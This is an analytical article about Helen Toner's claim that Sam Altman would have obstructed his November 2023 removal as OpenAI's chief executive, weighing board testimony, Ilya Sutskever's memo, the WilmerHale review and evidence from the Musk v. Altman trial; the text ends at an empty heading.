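# Helen Toner's claim that Sam Altman would "pull out all the stops" if warned of his firing

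## What Helen Toner said and what the board had done

On 28 May 2024 the podcast The TED AI Show released *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), an interview with Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former director of the AI company OpenAI. Toner explained how she and three other directors had fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, six months earlier. They had given him no warning because, she said, he would "pull out all the stops" to prevent the firing at the first hint of a move against him. Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter* (2024) described the interview as her fullest account to date.

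### The board and the removal

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm to raise capital. Microsoft later invested $13 billion but got no say in who ran the company. The nonprofit's board still governed the whole enterprise. Its directors answered to no shareholders (Fortune, 2023), and under OpenAI's charter their "primary fiduciary duty" was to humanity.

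Six people sat on that board in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. OpenAI called these three its independent directors, and they held no equity in the company.

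Sutskever sided with the three independent directors, which made four votes out of six. Under the bylaws, a majority could remove a director in writing, without a formal meeting or notice. The removal would have failed if any one of the four had withdrawn support, because three votes out of six is not a majority. Toner did not spell this out on the programme, but it helps to explain why she thought Altman could have stopped them.

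OpenAI (2023) announced Altman's removal on Friday 17 November. He would leave both his job and the board, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would become interim chief executive. The directors had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered their work. They offered no examples. Tong (2024) reported for Reuters, in *Ex-OpenAI board member provides her first detailed account of CEO ouster*, that Altman returned four days after the firing, once nearly all of the staff had threatened to leave. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, and D'Angelo kept his. Toner then said little in public for months, on advice, because an internal investigation was under way.

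### Toner's words in context

The podcast's host, Bilawal Sidhu, had heard a short version of the story from Toner at a TED conference in Vancouver a few weeks before, and asked her to tell it in full. She said the board's purpose was to put OpenAI's public mission ahead of profit, and that Altman had made that job difficult for years by withholding information and in some cases "outright lying to the board". In October 2023, two executives told the directors about their own problems with him. After several weeks of intensive discussion, the four directors concluded that OpenAI would be better off with a different chief executive.

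The much-repeated sentence comes at this point, about twelve and a half minutes into the recording. Toner said that once they had reached that conclusion, it was "very clear to all of us" how Altman would respond to "any inkling" that the board might act against his wishes. He would "pull out all the stops" and do everything he could to undermine the directors and keep them from reaching "the point of being able to fire him". They had therefore been "very careful, very deliberate" about whom they told, which was "essentially almost no one in advance" apart from their legal team. Two separate transcripts of The TED AI Show agree on this wording, apart from an occasional "you know".

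The trigger Toner describes is much broader than a warning of dismissal. Altman would have needed only an inkling that the board "might" do "something that went against him", which could presumably include opening an inquiry into his conduct or appointing a director he did not want. On her account, the danger was therefore already present during the weeks of discussion before the directors were ready to act, and testing their concerns on anyone who might mention them to Altman would have been risky.

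Toner was much less specific about what Altman would have done. She did not say whether "pull out all the stops" meant pressuring a wavering director, appealing to investors, trying to remove someone from the board, or something else. She was clearer about his aim, which would have been to stop the directors before they could vote. Her prediction therefore covers only the period before a removal, and in this answer she did not predict what Altman would do after one.

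### A belief, a prediction and a justification

In her answer, Toner reported what four board members thought, predicted how Altman would have reacted to a warning, and gave a reason for keeping quiet. Retellings tend to merge these three claims, although any one of them could be true while another was false.

Toner claimed that all four directors expected Altman to obstruct his removal if he learned of it. The best evidence for this would be notes and messages the directors wrote in the autumn of 2023. The next best would be testimony from the other three, because Toner spoke for "all of us" and only they can confirm that she described their views accurately. She was also speaking six months later, after losing her board seat in the affair. The secrecy itself is limited evidence that the directors expected obstruction, because boards often keep a chief executive's dismissal quiet for ordinary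 reasons, such as avoiding leaks.

Toner's prediction is that Altman would have obstructed his removal if warned. Nobody can check this directly, because he did not find out in time. His earlier dealings with directors who had displeased him and his conduct in the five days after the firing are indirect evidence, but neither settles the question. Fighting to get his job back after the firing does not show that he would have sabotaged the board while it was still deciding whether to remove him.

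Toner did not say what she would count as obstruction. Most chief executives who learned that their directors were discussing their dismissal would call a lawyer and ask for a hearing, and many boards would consider that proper. Toner evidently meant something worse when she spoke of undermining the board, but her prediction is easier or harder to believe depending on where she would draw the line.

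The case for secrecy is that this expectation justified telling almost no one in advance. Showing that the directors sincerely held it, or that it was correct, is not enough to make that case. Even if they were right about Altman, they might have chosen badly if their silence left the staff and Microsoft so unprepared that the removal could not last. They might also have acted reasonably on what they knew, even if they were wrong about him. The relevant evidence is about whom they could have told, how long before the announcement, and how likely Altman was to find out.

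The Decoder's *Former OpenAI board member gives her reasons for Sam Altman's short-lived dismissal*, published the week of the interview, said the directors had fired Altman abruptly "in an attempt to silence his potential opposition". This confuses the reason for the secrecy with the reason for the firing. According to Toner, the directors first decided that they could no longer trust Altman and that someone else should run OpenAI, and only then worried about how to carry out the decision.

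### Who knew, and when

The lawyers knew of the plan to fire Altman before anyone else outside the four directors. Toner treated this as too obvious to explain, and did not say when the directors had first consulted the lawyers.

On Thursday 16 November the four directors signed the document that ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive. Murati learned of it that night. She is the clearest exception to the directors' silence, but they could hardly have avoided telling her, since they were about to announce that she would run the company immediately. Sutskever texted Altman the same evening, asking to talk at noon the next day. The published description of that message does not suggest that it mentioned a dismissal.

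These details, apart from the signing, come from a post Brockman wrote on X on the day of the firing, which Axios' *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* (2023) printed in full. Brockman was not a neutral witness, since he had lost his board seat that day and resigned from the company, but he gave times to the minute. At noon on Friday Altman joined a video call and found every director there except Brockman. Sutskever told him he was being fired and the news would go out very soon. At 12:19 Sutskever texted Brockman to ask for a quick call, and at 12:23 he sent the link. On that call Brockman learned that he was off the board but could keep his job. OpenAI published its announcement around the same time, and the rest of the management team found out shortly afterwards.

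Altman learned of his firing perhaps twenty minutes before it was announced, after the directors had already decided. They had also kept the decision from the board's chairman.

Accounts differ on when Microsoft learned of the firing. A person familiar with the situation told Axios that the company found out one minute before the public did. *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella, the biggest OpenAI investor, was blindsided* (Singh, 2023) reported that Nadella had twenty minutes' notice. Nadella testified in May 2026 that he had no prior knowledge of the firing, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. Windows Central reported him saying that someone pulled him out of a meeting to tell him after the firing.

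By all of these accounts, Microsoft learned of the firing too late to warn Altman. The directors had signed the papers the day before, so a call at either time would have come after the decision. If Brockman's times are right, Nadella would have heard at about the same time as Altman, even with twenty minutes' notice.

Toner's remark is often paraphrased as saying that the board didn't warn Altman or Microsoft because Altman would have pulled out all the stops. The part about Microsoft is an inference, since Toner never mentions the company in the episode. Only Sidhu does, when he introduces the story and refers to Microsoft's investments in OpenAI and its job offer to Altman after the firing.

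Toner's "almost no one" plainly excludes Microsoft, but she doesn't say why the board left it out. The usual guess, which is sensible, is that a call to Nadella could easily have given Altman the inkling that the directors feared, since Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake and worked closely with him. The directors may also have thought that a company with no vote on the matter had no claim to advance notice. Toner's words are compatible with either reason, or with both.

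### Musk v. Altman

Much of the later evidence about the firing came from a lawsuit, mainly about other matters, that Elon Musk filed in 2024 against Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk had helped found OpenAI, given it $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. He accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charitable mission he had funded and enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. He wanted the court to make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk, who by then owned the rival company xAI, was trying to damage a competitor.

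The events of November 2023 came up in the case because they bore on Altman's honesty. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), Musk presented his suit as a response to deceptive conduct that the directors had noticed when they fired Altman. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility on the stand.

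Some of that testimony came from depositions, in which lawyers question a witness under oath before the trial. The public usually sees a deposition only if one side files it with the court or uses it at trial, and both happened in this case. By January 2026, thousands of pages of evidence had been unsealed, and the journalist Alex Heath drew on them for *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026). Jurors in Oakland, California, later watched Toner's and Murati's depositions on video, and Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) described the recordings in The Verge's running coverage of the trial. Toner's was to last about an hour.

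Sworn testimony deserves more weight than remarks on a podcast, because witnesses can be prosecuted for lying and questioned by opposing lawyers. It is still limited as a historical record, because the lawyers asked about what served their clients, and the witnesses were recalling events that had since become famous and in which their own reputations were at stake.

The trial lasted three weeks and ended on 18 May 2026. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), an NPR report, says the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory and did not bind Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, but she agreed with it and dismissed the case. The time limit was three years, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Whether Musk had sued in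 time was the first question on the verdict form, and the jurors went no further, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

The court therefore did not decide why the directors had fired Altman, whether he had misled them, or what he would have done with a day's notice. A ruling on the substance of Musk's claims might not have settled these questions either, since the claims concerned the use of a charity's money and mission. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff told reporters that Musk would appeal.

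## What the directors had seen before they decided

The four directors had many complaints about Altman by November 2023, but only some help explain why they expected him to obstruct his removal. The most relevant are disputes over board seats, because a chief executive who has tried to push out one director might well try it again to save his job. The better-known complaints, about things Altman misreported or left out, help explain why the directors stopped trusting him. But a chief executive can be evasive with a board without being likely to sabotage it.

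### Disputes over seats on the board

The earliest of these disputes concerned D'Angelo. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) printed Toner's deposition account of it at length. D'Angelo's company, Quora, makes Poe, a product that runs on language models from OpenAI and some of its competitors. The directors had already discussed conflicts of interest in detail and agreed that no board member should be closely involved with a company that trained its own advanced models in competition with OpenAI. Quora trained no such models, but in April 2023 Altman emailed the board that D'Angelo had too large a conflict and seemed to need to step down, and asked whether the others agreed.

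Toner replied that D'Angelo did not meet the test they had set. Brockman then gave a different reason for removing him, saying that D'Angelo's position as both a customer and a director made communication inside the company difficult. Toner telephoned Altman and persuaded him to raise the problem with D'Angelo first, and the matter seemed to go away. She testified that she later learned Altman had never tried to solve the problem with D'Angelo and had only told him that he disliked Poe's use of models from Anthropic, a rival AI company. Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" to remove D'Angelo because he had become a more active director after seeing a demonstration of GPT-4 in the summer of 2022.

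This is probably the best evidence from before autumn 2023 for the prediction. Toner gave it under oath, and the emails she described could confirm much of it. The switch from one reason to another makes her suspicion easier to believe, but she is inferring Altman's motive. A director whose company buys from both OpenAI and its rivals does have a conflict of interest, even if that conflict falls short of the limit the board had agreed. Altman also did far less than "pull out all the stops", since he put his proposal to the whole board in writing and dropped it when Toner objected.

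By October 2023 Toner had published a research paper that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Altman told her that month that she had harmed the company, according to The Wall Street Journal, and then approached other directors about removing her. People with knowledge of those conversations told The New York Times that he said McCauley wanted Toner off the board. When other directors asked McCauley about this, she called it "absolutely false". *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, a post that compares Toner's claims with the public record, notes that the newspapers differed on how bad this was. The Journal wrote only that Altman had left "a misleading perception" of another director's view, which might describe a careless remark.

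When that post appeared, Toner was the only person making the accusation under her own name. McCauley has since supported it under oath. In the extracts Heath published, a lawyer asked McCauley whether one of the incidents behind the firing was Altman misrepresenting her as having said that Toner should obviously leave, and she answered yes. Her testimony makes the allegation much stronger, but she has first-hand knowledge only of what she said herself. Proof of what Altman claimed she had said would have to come from the director he was talking to.

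McCauley's opinion would probably have mattered because removing Toner would have taken four of the six directors' votes, and hers would have been the fourth, after Altman's, Brockman's and Sutskever's. Altman could probably count on Brockman, who had backed him over D'Angelo. Sutskever testified that he had discussed Toner's departure with Altman and had "at least at one point" supported it.

Sutskever supported asking Toner to leave. He thought the paper was a strange thing for a director to publish, and "not far from obviously inappropriate". By his own account, he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, so he had no wish to protect him. His support therefore suggests that Altman's complaint about the paper was not simply an excuse to get rid of a critic.

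Toner put this episode in late October, when the directors were "already talking pretty seriously" about whether to fire Altman, so it cannot have started those talks. It may have had more influence on how they fired him, since they had just watched him canvass directors one at a time against a colleague. But in the accounts given so far, he was reacting to a published paper, not to a threat to his own job.

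The directors had also failed for months to agree on new members. Heath reports that OpenAI considered four AI safety experts, Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner agreed with a lawyer's description of Altman as dragging his feet, and said he had contributed significantly to the deadlock. She recalled that the people he suggested instead mostly had commercial start-up backgrounds. McCauley testified that the failure to add independent directors and a safety expert "exacerbated our concerns". This is weaker evidence for the prediction than the attempts to remove sitting directors, because a chief executive can reasonably want business experience on the board of a fast-growing company, and the directors who disagreed with Altman also contributed to the deadlock.

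Toner took a harsher view of a proposed political donation, which she thought showed "total disregard for the board's independence". Altman wanted to give what she believed was several hundred thousand dollars to the campaign of Will Hurd, a former director whom he expected to return to the board. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo told him it seemed very inappropriate, and he did not go ahead. This is a second case of Altman telling the directors what he wanted to do and stopping when they objected.

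Altman responded to Toner in general terms in an interview the day after the podcast came out, saying he "very significantly" disagreed with her recollection of events.

### Complaints about honesty

On the podcast, Toner blamed the firing on a pattern of dishonesty and rejected speculation that a technical advance had frightened the directors (Fortune, 2024). Her best-known example is that the board learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from Twitter. She repeated this under oath, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She testified that it had not surprised her because she was used to the board not being well informed. She concluded from this that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson,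 Lopatto and Field, 2026). Shivon Zilis, another former director, remembered a stronger reaction, telling the jury that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern". Zilis is close to Musk, and his lawyers represented her.

Altman has not denied that OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling the directors beforehand. He replied that OpenAI regarded it as a low-key research release, that the model behind it had been available for about eight months, and that he had talked a lot with the board about a broader release plan. The Atlantic reported that some employees had bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* accepts that the board wasn't told but doubts that this shows misconduct, since nobody has produced a rule or an instruction that Altman broke. That seems fair. The omission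 fits Toner's account of a board denied information, but it is very little evidence of what Altman would have done to avoid being fired.

In her deposition, Toner said that the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in young AI companies, came up by accident. Other founders and investors at a dinner asked D'Angelo how the fund worked and whether it was fair to OpenAI's own investors. He emailed the board to find out, and in the exchange that followed the directors learned that Altman owned the fund. Toner objected that he had not disclosed this while serving as a director who supposedly had no financial interest in OpenAI.

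OpenAI said it had put the fund in Altman's name because that was the easiest way to start quickly, that it had always meant the arrangement to be temporary, and that he had no personal investment or financial interest in it. His ownership ended in 2024. Toner, however, testified that he had "a financial stake". A person can legally own a fund without being entitled to its profits, so the fund's own papers could settle the disagreement. The directors apparently heard about his ownership only because D'Angelo asked. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Altman also confirmed in court that he had an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he used to run.

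Toner also said on the podcast that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety procedures several times, but she gave no details. McCauley gave some in her deposition, where she agreed that three incidents had counted against him. He had told the directors that the safety board, an internal group that reviewed new models, had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. He had not told them about a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without the safety board's review. And he had said that OpenAI's legal department thought a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need review.

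Murati gave evidence about the last of these from her own dealings with Altman. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had excused a new model from review. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Her testimony is serious, first-hand and sworn, but McCauley and Sutskever add less to it than they seem to. McCauley said that the directors had seen screenshots about the incident, and Sutskever testified that the screenshots on this subject in his memo had all come from Murati. Sutskever had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the OpenAI executive whose opinion Altman was said to have misreported, and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had in fact gone through review.

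Toner said Altman had been fired from Y Combinator, to suggest that his conduct at OpenAI was nothing new. The Washington Post had reported in November 2023, citing three anonymous people, that the incubator asked him to leave. Its co-founder Paul Graham denied that it had fired him. Graham said Altman had been running both organisations, and when OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary with him as its chief executive, Graham's co-founder Jessica Livingston told him to choose one. Graham said they would have been happy for him to choose Y Combinator. Graham is friendly to Altman, but he was in a position to know and spoke under his own name. Toner's claim that Altman was fired from Y Combinator looks wrong, or at least too strong.

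She also said that managers at Altman's first company, Loopt, which made a location-sharing app, had twice asked its board to fire him. The Wall Street Journal reported this in December 2023, a month after OpenAI's directors had acted, citing anonymous sources who described complaints of "deceptive and chaotic behavior". Loopt's board kept him, with support from the investment firm Sequoia, until the company was sold in 2012. Toner presented both this story and the Y Combinator one as having emerged since the firing. They may make her account more persuasive, but they are poor evidence of what the directors believed in November, except that a version of the Y Combinator story did reach the independent directors before the firing, through Sutskever.

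At the trial in 2026, Steven Molo, a lawyer for Musk, asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman said he believed so. When asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said he had told the occasional lie, according to the Daily Journal. Molo then asked whether people had repeatedly called him deceptive and a liar, and Altman replied, "I have heard people say that."

### The memo that Sutskever kept from Altman

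Sutskever's testimony is the closest support for Toner's account of what the board believed. Musk's lawyers questioned him under oath in San Francisco on 1 October 2025, largely about a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct that he had sent to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner in the autumn of 2023. Near the top, he had written that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. Sutskever testified that he had thought the right response was to fire Altman.

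Molo asked Sutskever why he had not sent the memo to Altman. Sutskever answered that if Altman learned of "these discussions", he would "find a way to make them disappear". In his previous answer, Sutskever had said he left the other directors out because he was having "the discussions" only with the independent ones.

According to at least one summary of the deposition, Sutskever worried that Altman would make documents disappear. In this answer, Sutskever said he feared that Altman would shut down a conversation, not that he would destroy evidence. The same summary uses "pull out all the stops" in its account of his testimony, although the phrase is Toner's, from the podcast, so a reader could easily think that two directors had independently chosen the same words.

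The mistake may stem partly from Sutskever's use of a form of disappearing email to send the memo. His message was the only thing set to disappear in this part of his testimony. He was worried that the memo would leak, and when Molo asked what he feared would happen if it did, he called it "a generalized concern".

Correctly quoted, Sutskever supports Toner on the central point. Both thought that Altman would stop the directors from getting any further if he found out what they were discussing. Sutskever's version is milder and vaguer. He did not say how Altman would make the discussions disappear, and changing one director's mind would have been enough. He was also recalling his reasons almost two years later, when Toner's explanation was well known. It is harder to attribute his behaviour in 2023 to hindsight, when he sent the memo to only three directors by a method meant to leave no copy.

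Sutskever's reasons for waiting to act support the same conclusion. He testified that removing Altman had not been feasible until a series of departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". This shows that he expected a board with a friendly majority to keep Altman, but not that he expected foul play, since Altman would not have needed any. Sutskever also sent the independent directors a similar memo criticising Brockman, the board's chairman, which may help explain why they told him nothing either.

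Sutskever had little to gain by testifying that he had hidden a memo from Altman for fear of what Altman would do. He still had a financial stake in OpenAI, whose value had risen since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. He had also changed sides within days of the firing.

Toner and Sutskever disagree about how it began. According to Robertson and colleagues, Toner testified that it started when Sutskever reached out to talk about his serious concerns. In 2024 a lawyer for Sutskever called claims that he approached the board "categorically false". In his deposition, Sutskever said that he wrote the memo because the independent directors asked him to, after they had already discussed its subject with him. He thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo, who asked whether he had screenshots. Both testimonies may be right, since Sutskever could have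 started the conversation and D'Angelo could then have asked for proof. The lawyer's denial is hard to reconcile with Toner's testimony.

### Murati's part in the evidence

Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, as did several of its stories. One was that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for creating chaos and pitting people against each other. Murati had heard this from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and passed it on to Sutskever, who did not check it with Lightcap. The story was at least third-hand by the time the independent directors read it. Sutskever also wrote that Brockman had essentially been fired from the payments company Stripe. Murati had told him this too, and he did not ask Brockman about it.

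The part of the memo most relevant to the prediction was headed "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback". If Altman had punished an executive for criticising him, the directors had good reason to fear how he would treat people who wanted to remove him. Sutskever did not speak to Diane Yoon, a colleague who had been present at meetings between Murati and Altman and could have given an independent account of them.

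He said he had "fully believed" Murati. Asked at the deposition whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said he had not, but that he had learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. He now considered second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation".

In 2024, Murati played down her role after The New York Times reported that her complaints had helped bring about the firing. Her lawyer said it was "flat wrong" that she had approached the board to get Altman fired or had supported its actions. She told staff that individual directors had asked her for feedback and that she had given them only "feedback Sam already knew". This narrow denial left open the possibility that she had supplied a good deal of material once asked. Toner complained on the podcast that the two executives who spoke to the board, whom press reports identified as Murati and Sutskever,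 had since "tried to minimize what they told us".

A document from the trial supports part of Murati's version. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a list of complaints that she wrote in September 2022 and apparently gave to Altman. In it, she wrote that constant panic about projects and people was creating "chaos and churn", and asked him to bring his concerns to her directly instead of letting her hear them from others. Altman therefore seems to have known about some of her criticisms more than a year before the firing. But "feedback Sam already knew" does not so easily cover gossip about Y Combinator and Stripe, or a screenshot of texts between Altman and Brockman that Sutskever believed Murati had given him.

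In testimony that jurors saw in May 2026, Murati stood by her criticisms and called her concerns "completely management related". She also said that Altman had undermined her and pitted executives against each other, which matches what Sutskever had written in the memo. Since she was his main source, the match shows that he had reported her view accurately and that she still held it under oath, but it doesn't independently confirm the conduct. According to Field, Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the directors' own.

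Some of what the directors relied on in the autumn of 2023 came from one executive, and nobody had checked it with the other people involved, though none of this makes the board's belief less sincere. In the memo, Sutskever had suggested several colleagues the directors might want to talk to, but he did not know whether anyone had done so. The other directors may have held back because they feared Altman would find out. Sutskever did not speak to these colleagues himself because, he said, "It didn't occur to me."

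## How OpenAI, Bret Taylor, Altman and Microsoft responded

OpenAI first replied to Toner in the same episode of The TED AI Show. A couple of hours before finishing the episode, the show's makers sent Altman a transcript and invited him to respond. Bret Taylor, a technology executive who had become chairman of OpenAI's board after the firing, replied, and Sidhu read his response at the end of the episode. OpenAI therefore had Toner's exact words, including the sentence about pulling out all the stops, but little time to answer them.

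### Taylor's statement

Taylor made three points, none of which denies the prediction. He first said that the board was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues", which does not dispute anything she said.

Taylor then cited a review of the firing by the law firm WilmerHale, which had concluded that the old board's decision did not stem from worries about how safe or secure OpenAI's products were, how fast it was developing them, the state of its finances, or what it had told customers, investors and business partners. That finding concerns why the directors fired Altman, not why they gave him no warning, and it hardly contradicts Toner on the motive. According to Kanebridge News' *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*, she had already said in December 2023 that the reason was a lack of trust, not safety. Her complaint on the podcast that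 Altman misinformed the board about safety procedures is closer to what Taylor addressed, but it is still a complaint about honesty.

Taylor's last point was that over 95% of employees, including senior leaders, had asked for Altman's return and the old board's resignation. Their letter, written after the firing, is good evidence that the directors had lost the staff's support, but not of what Altman would have done if warned a week earlier.

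Taylor left out the parts of WilmerHale's review that bear most directly on Toner's remark. The firm had also found that the directors gave key stakeholders no advance notice, an obvious point to raise against her defense of the secrecy. It had attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, which would have helped her case.

### The WilmerHale review

The directors who had fired Altman demanded an investigation as a condition of leaving the board, Ronan Farrow said in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*. Farrow is a reporter who profiled Altman for The New Yorker in 2026. Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary who had also just joined the board, formed the committee that oversaw the investigation. They interviewed several law firms and chose two WilmerHale lawyers, Anjan Sahni and Hallie B. Levin, according to Taylor's update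 in OpenAI (2023).

The committee hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. The firm's lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews with former directors, executives, the old board's advisers and others. They finished in March 2024, and OpenAI then published a summary of their findings.

Several of the review's findings favour the old board. WilmerHale found that a loss of trust between the directors and Altman led to the firing, that the board's 17 November announcement accurately described its decision and reasons, and that the board acted within its "broad discretion". According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster comes to a close* (2024), Taylor told reporters that the review also concluded that the board "acted in good faith", a phrase that is not in the published summary. This conclusion supports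 the view that the directors were sincere, although Taylor did not say that it covered their expectations of how Altman would react.

WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted on "an abridged timeframe", without telling key stakeholders in advance, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to address their concerns. It concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

That last phrase does not clear Altman, because conduct can justify a dismissal without requiring one, and WilmerHale accepted that the directors were entitled to dismiss him. The finding that the announcement accurately gave the directors' reasons implies that they believed Altman had not been candid with them, but they could have been mistaken.

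WilmerHale and Toner agree on the facts about the secrecy. Toner added a reason for it, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether the lawyers heard it or found it convincing. Her reason could also explain some of the other shortcomings, since Altman could not have answered the directors' concerns without learning of them, and a full inquiry would have meant questioning people who might have told him. Giving Altman a hearing would have risked the whole decision if the directors were right about him; otherwise, they denied him one needlessly.

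WilmerHale found that the directors had expected the firing to ease OpenAI's internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company, which is harder to reconcile with Toner's account. Sutskever has since supported this finding under oath, testifying in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". It seems odd to believe that Altman would do everything in his power to keep his job, yet expect little trouble once he had lost it. Perhaps the directors assumed that his power would end with his job. This would fit Toner's words, which concern only the time before the vote, but it would also mean that the directors had thought much harder about the days before the firing than the days after it.

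Outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale reached its conclusions. In March 2024, OODA Loop described a report that the lawyers had submitted and OpenAI had not published, but Farrow said the lawyers never put their findings in writing and instead briefed the committee orally. The public got a press release of about 800 words. Farrow contrasted this with WilmerHale's investigations of the corporate scandals at Enron and WorldCom, which produced hundreds of published pages. Altman told Farrow he believed everyone who joined the board afterwards had received a briefing, but a person with direct knowledge told Farrow this was a lie.

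The summary is therefore best treated as a statement by OpenAI, which published it while announcing its full confidence in Altman. The findings that favor the old board are probably the most reliable, because OpenAI had no obvious motive to invent them. Sutskever's deposition also supports the finding about haste. He said the process "was rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

Much less follows from what OpenAI left out. When the review ended, Toner and McCauley said in a joint statement that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation Reinstates Him to Board* (2024). OpenAI published no finding on whether Altman had deceived or manipulated anyone. WilmerHale may have rejected those accusations, accepted some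 of them, or decided it did not need to rule on them. It is also unclear whether any of the four directors told the lawyers that they had expected Altman to obstruct the board. If one did, WilmerHale's interview notes from the winter of 2023 would be much better evidence of the board's belief than a podcast recorded the following May.

### Taylor's independence

In testimony that Heath published, McCauley said she had been concerned about Taylor's ability to make "disinterested decisions" involving Altman. Altman had proposed Taylor as a director in the months before the firing, when the board was trying to expand, and D'Angelo interviewed him then. McCauley recalled that Taylor himself may have raised the problem by saying that he had known Altman for a very long time and had many connections to him.

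McCauley heavily qualified this account, and she seems to have heard about the conversation from D'Angelo. If her memory is right, Taylor deserves some credit for being open about the conflict. But he then became one of two people overseeing an inquiry into a dispute between Altman and the directors who had fired him.

Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked Sutskever whether he had any reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers. He said "No", and then "Nothing to my knowledge". Eddy then asked about the integrity of the investigation, and he said he had been "too removed" to judge it, although WilmerHale had interviewed him. His answer about independence is limited support for the review, because he said only that he knew of no reason for concern, whereas McCauley described a specific one. He may never have heard what Taylor told D'Angelo.

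The trial produced some evidence that Altman had a say in choosing the new board. Molo presented texts that Altman, Nadella and Taylor exchanged on the weekend after the firing, according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Had 'Hair-Raising' Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*. He also pressed Altman on his conditions for coming back, which included removing the old board and vetting a new one with Nadella's approval, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*. Taylor and Summers have pointed out that the old board, including Toner and McCauley, asked them to serve. Both accounts can be true, since the old directors were negotiating with Altman while most of the staff threatened to leave.

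Before the firing, Altman had wanted one of the two people who later received WilmerHale's findings to be on the board. None of this shows that WilmerHale got anything wrong, but doubts about the committee made a written report matter more. It is some reassurance that D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman, was still on the board when it declared its confidence in Altman, a conclusion Taylor called unanimous.

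### The exchange in The Economist

Toner and McCauley had also written an article for The Economist that discussed events at OpenAI and warned against relying on AI companies to govern themselves. Taylor and Summers replied in the magazine on 30 May 2024, two days after the podcast came out. Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reported that they rejected the idea that safety concerns had made Altman's removal necessary.

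The reply relies on the same WilmerHale finding as Taylor's podcast statement but stretches it. WilmerHale found that safety concerns had not motivated the directors, while Taylor and Summers wrote that the review had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern "necessitated" replacing Altman. A finding about the directors' motives cannot settle whether safety concerns would have given them good grounds to replace him, although the finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal gives Taylor and Summers some support.

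Taylor and Summers also cited their own experience. In six months of almost daily contact with OpenAI, they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" and consistently collegial with his managers. This first-hand account counters the complaint that he kept directors in the dark. It has little bearing on Toner's prediction, which was about how Altman would treat directors who were trying to remove him, because Taylor and Summers had publicly backed him. Altman also had good reason to be careful with the board then, since the previous one had fired him over concerns about his candour.

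### Altman's answers

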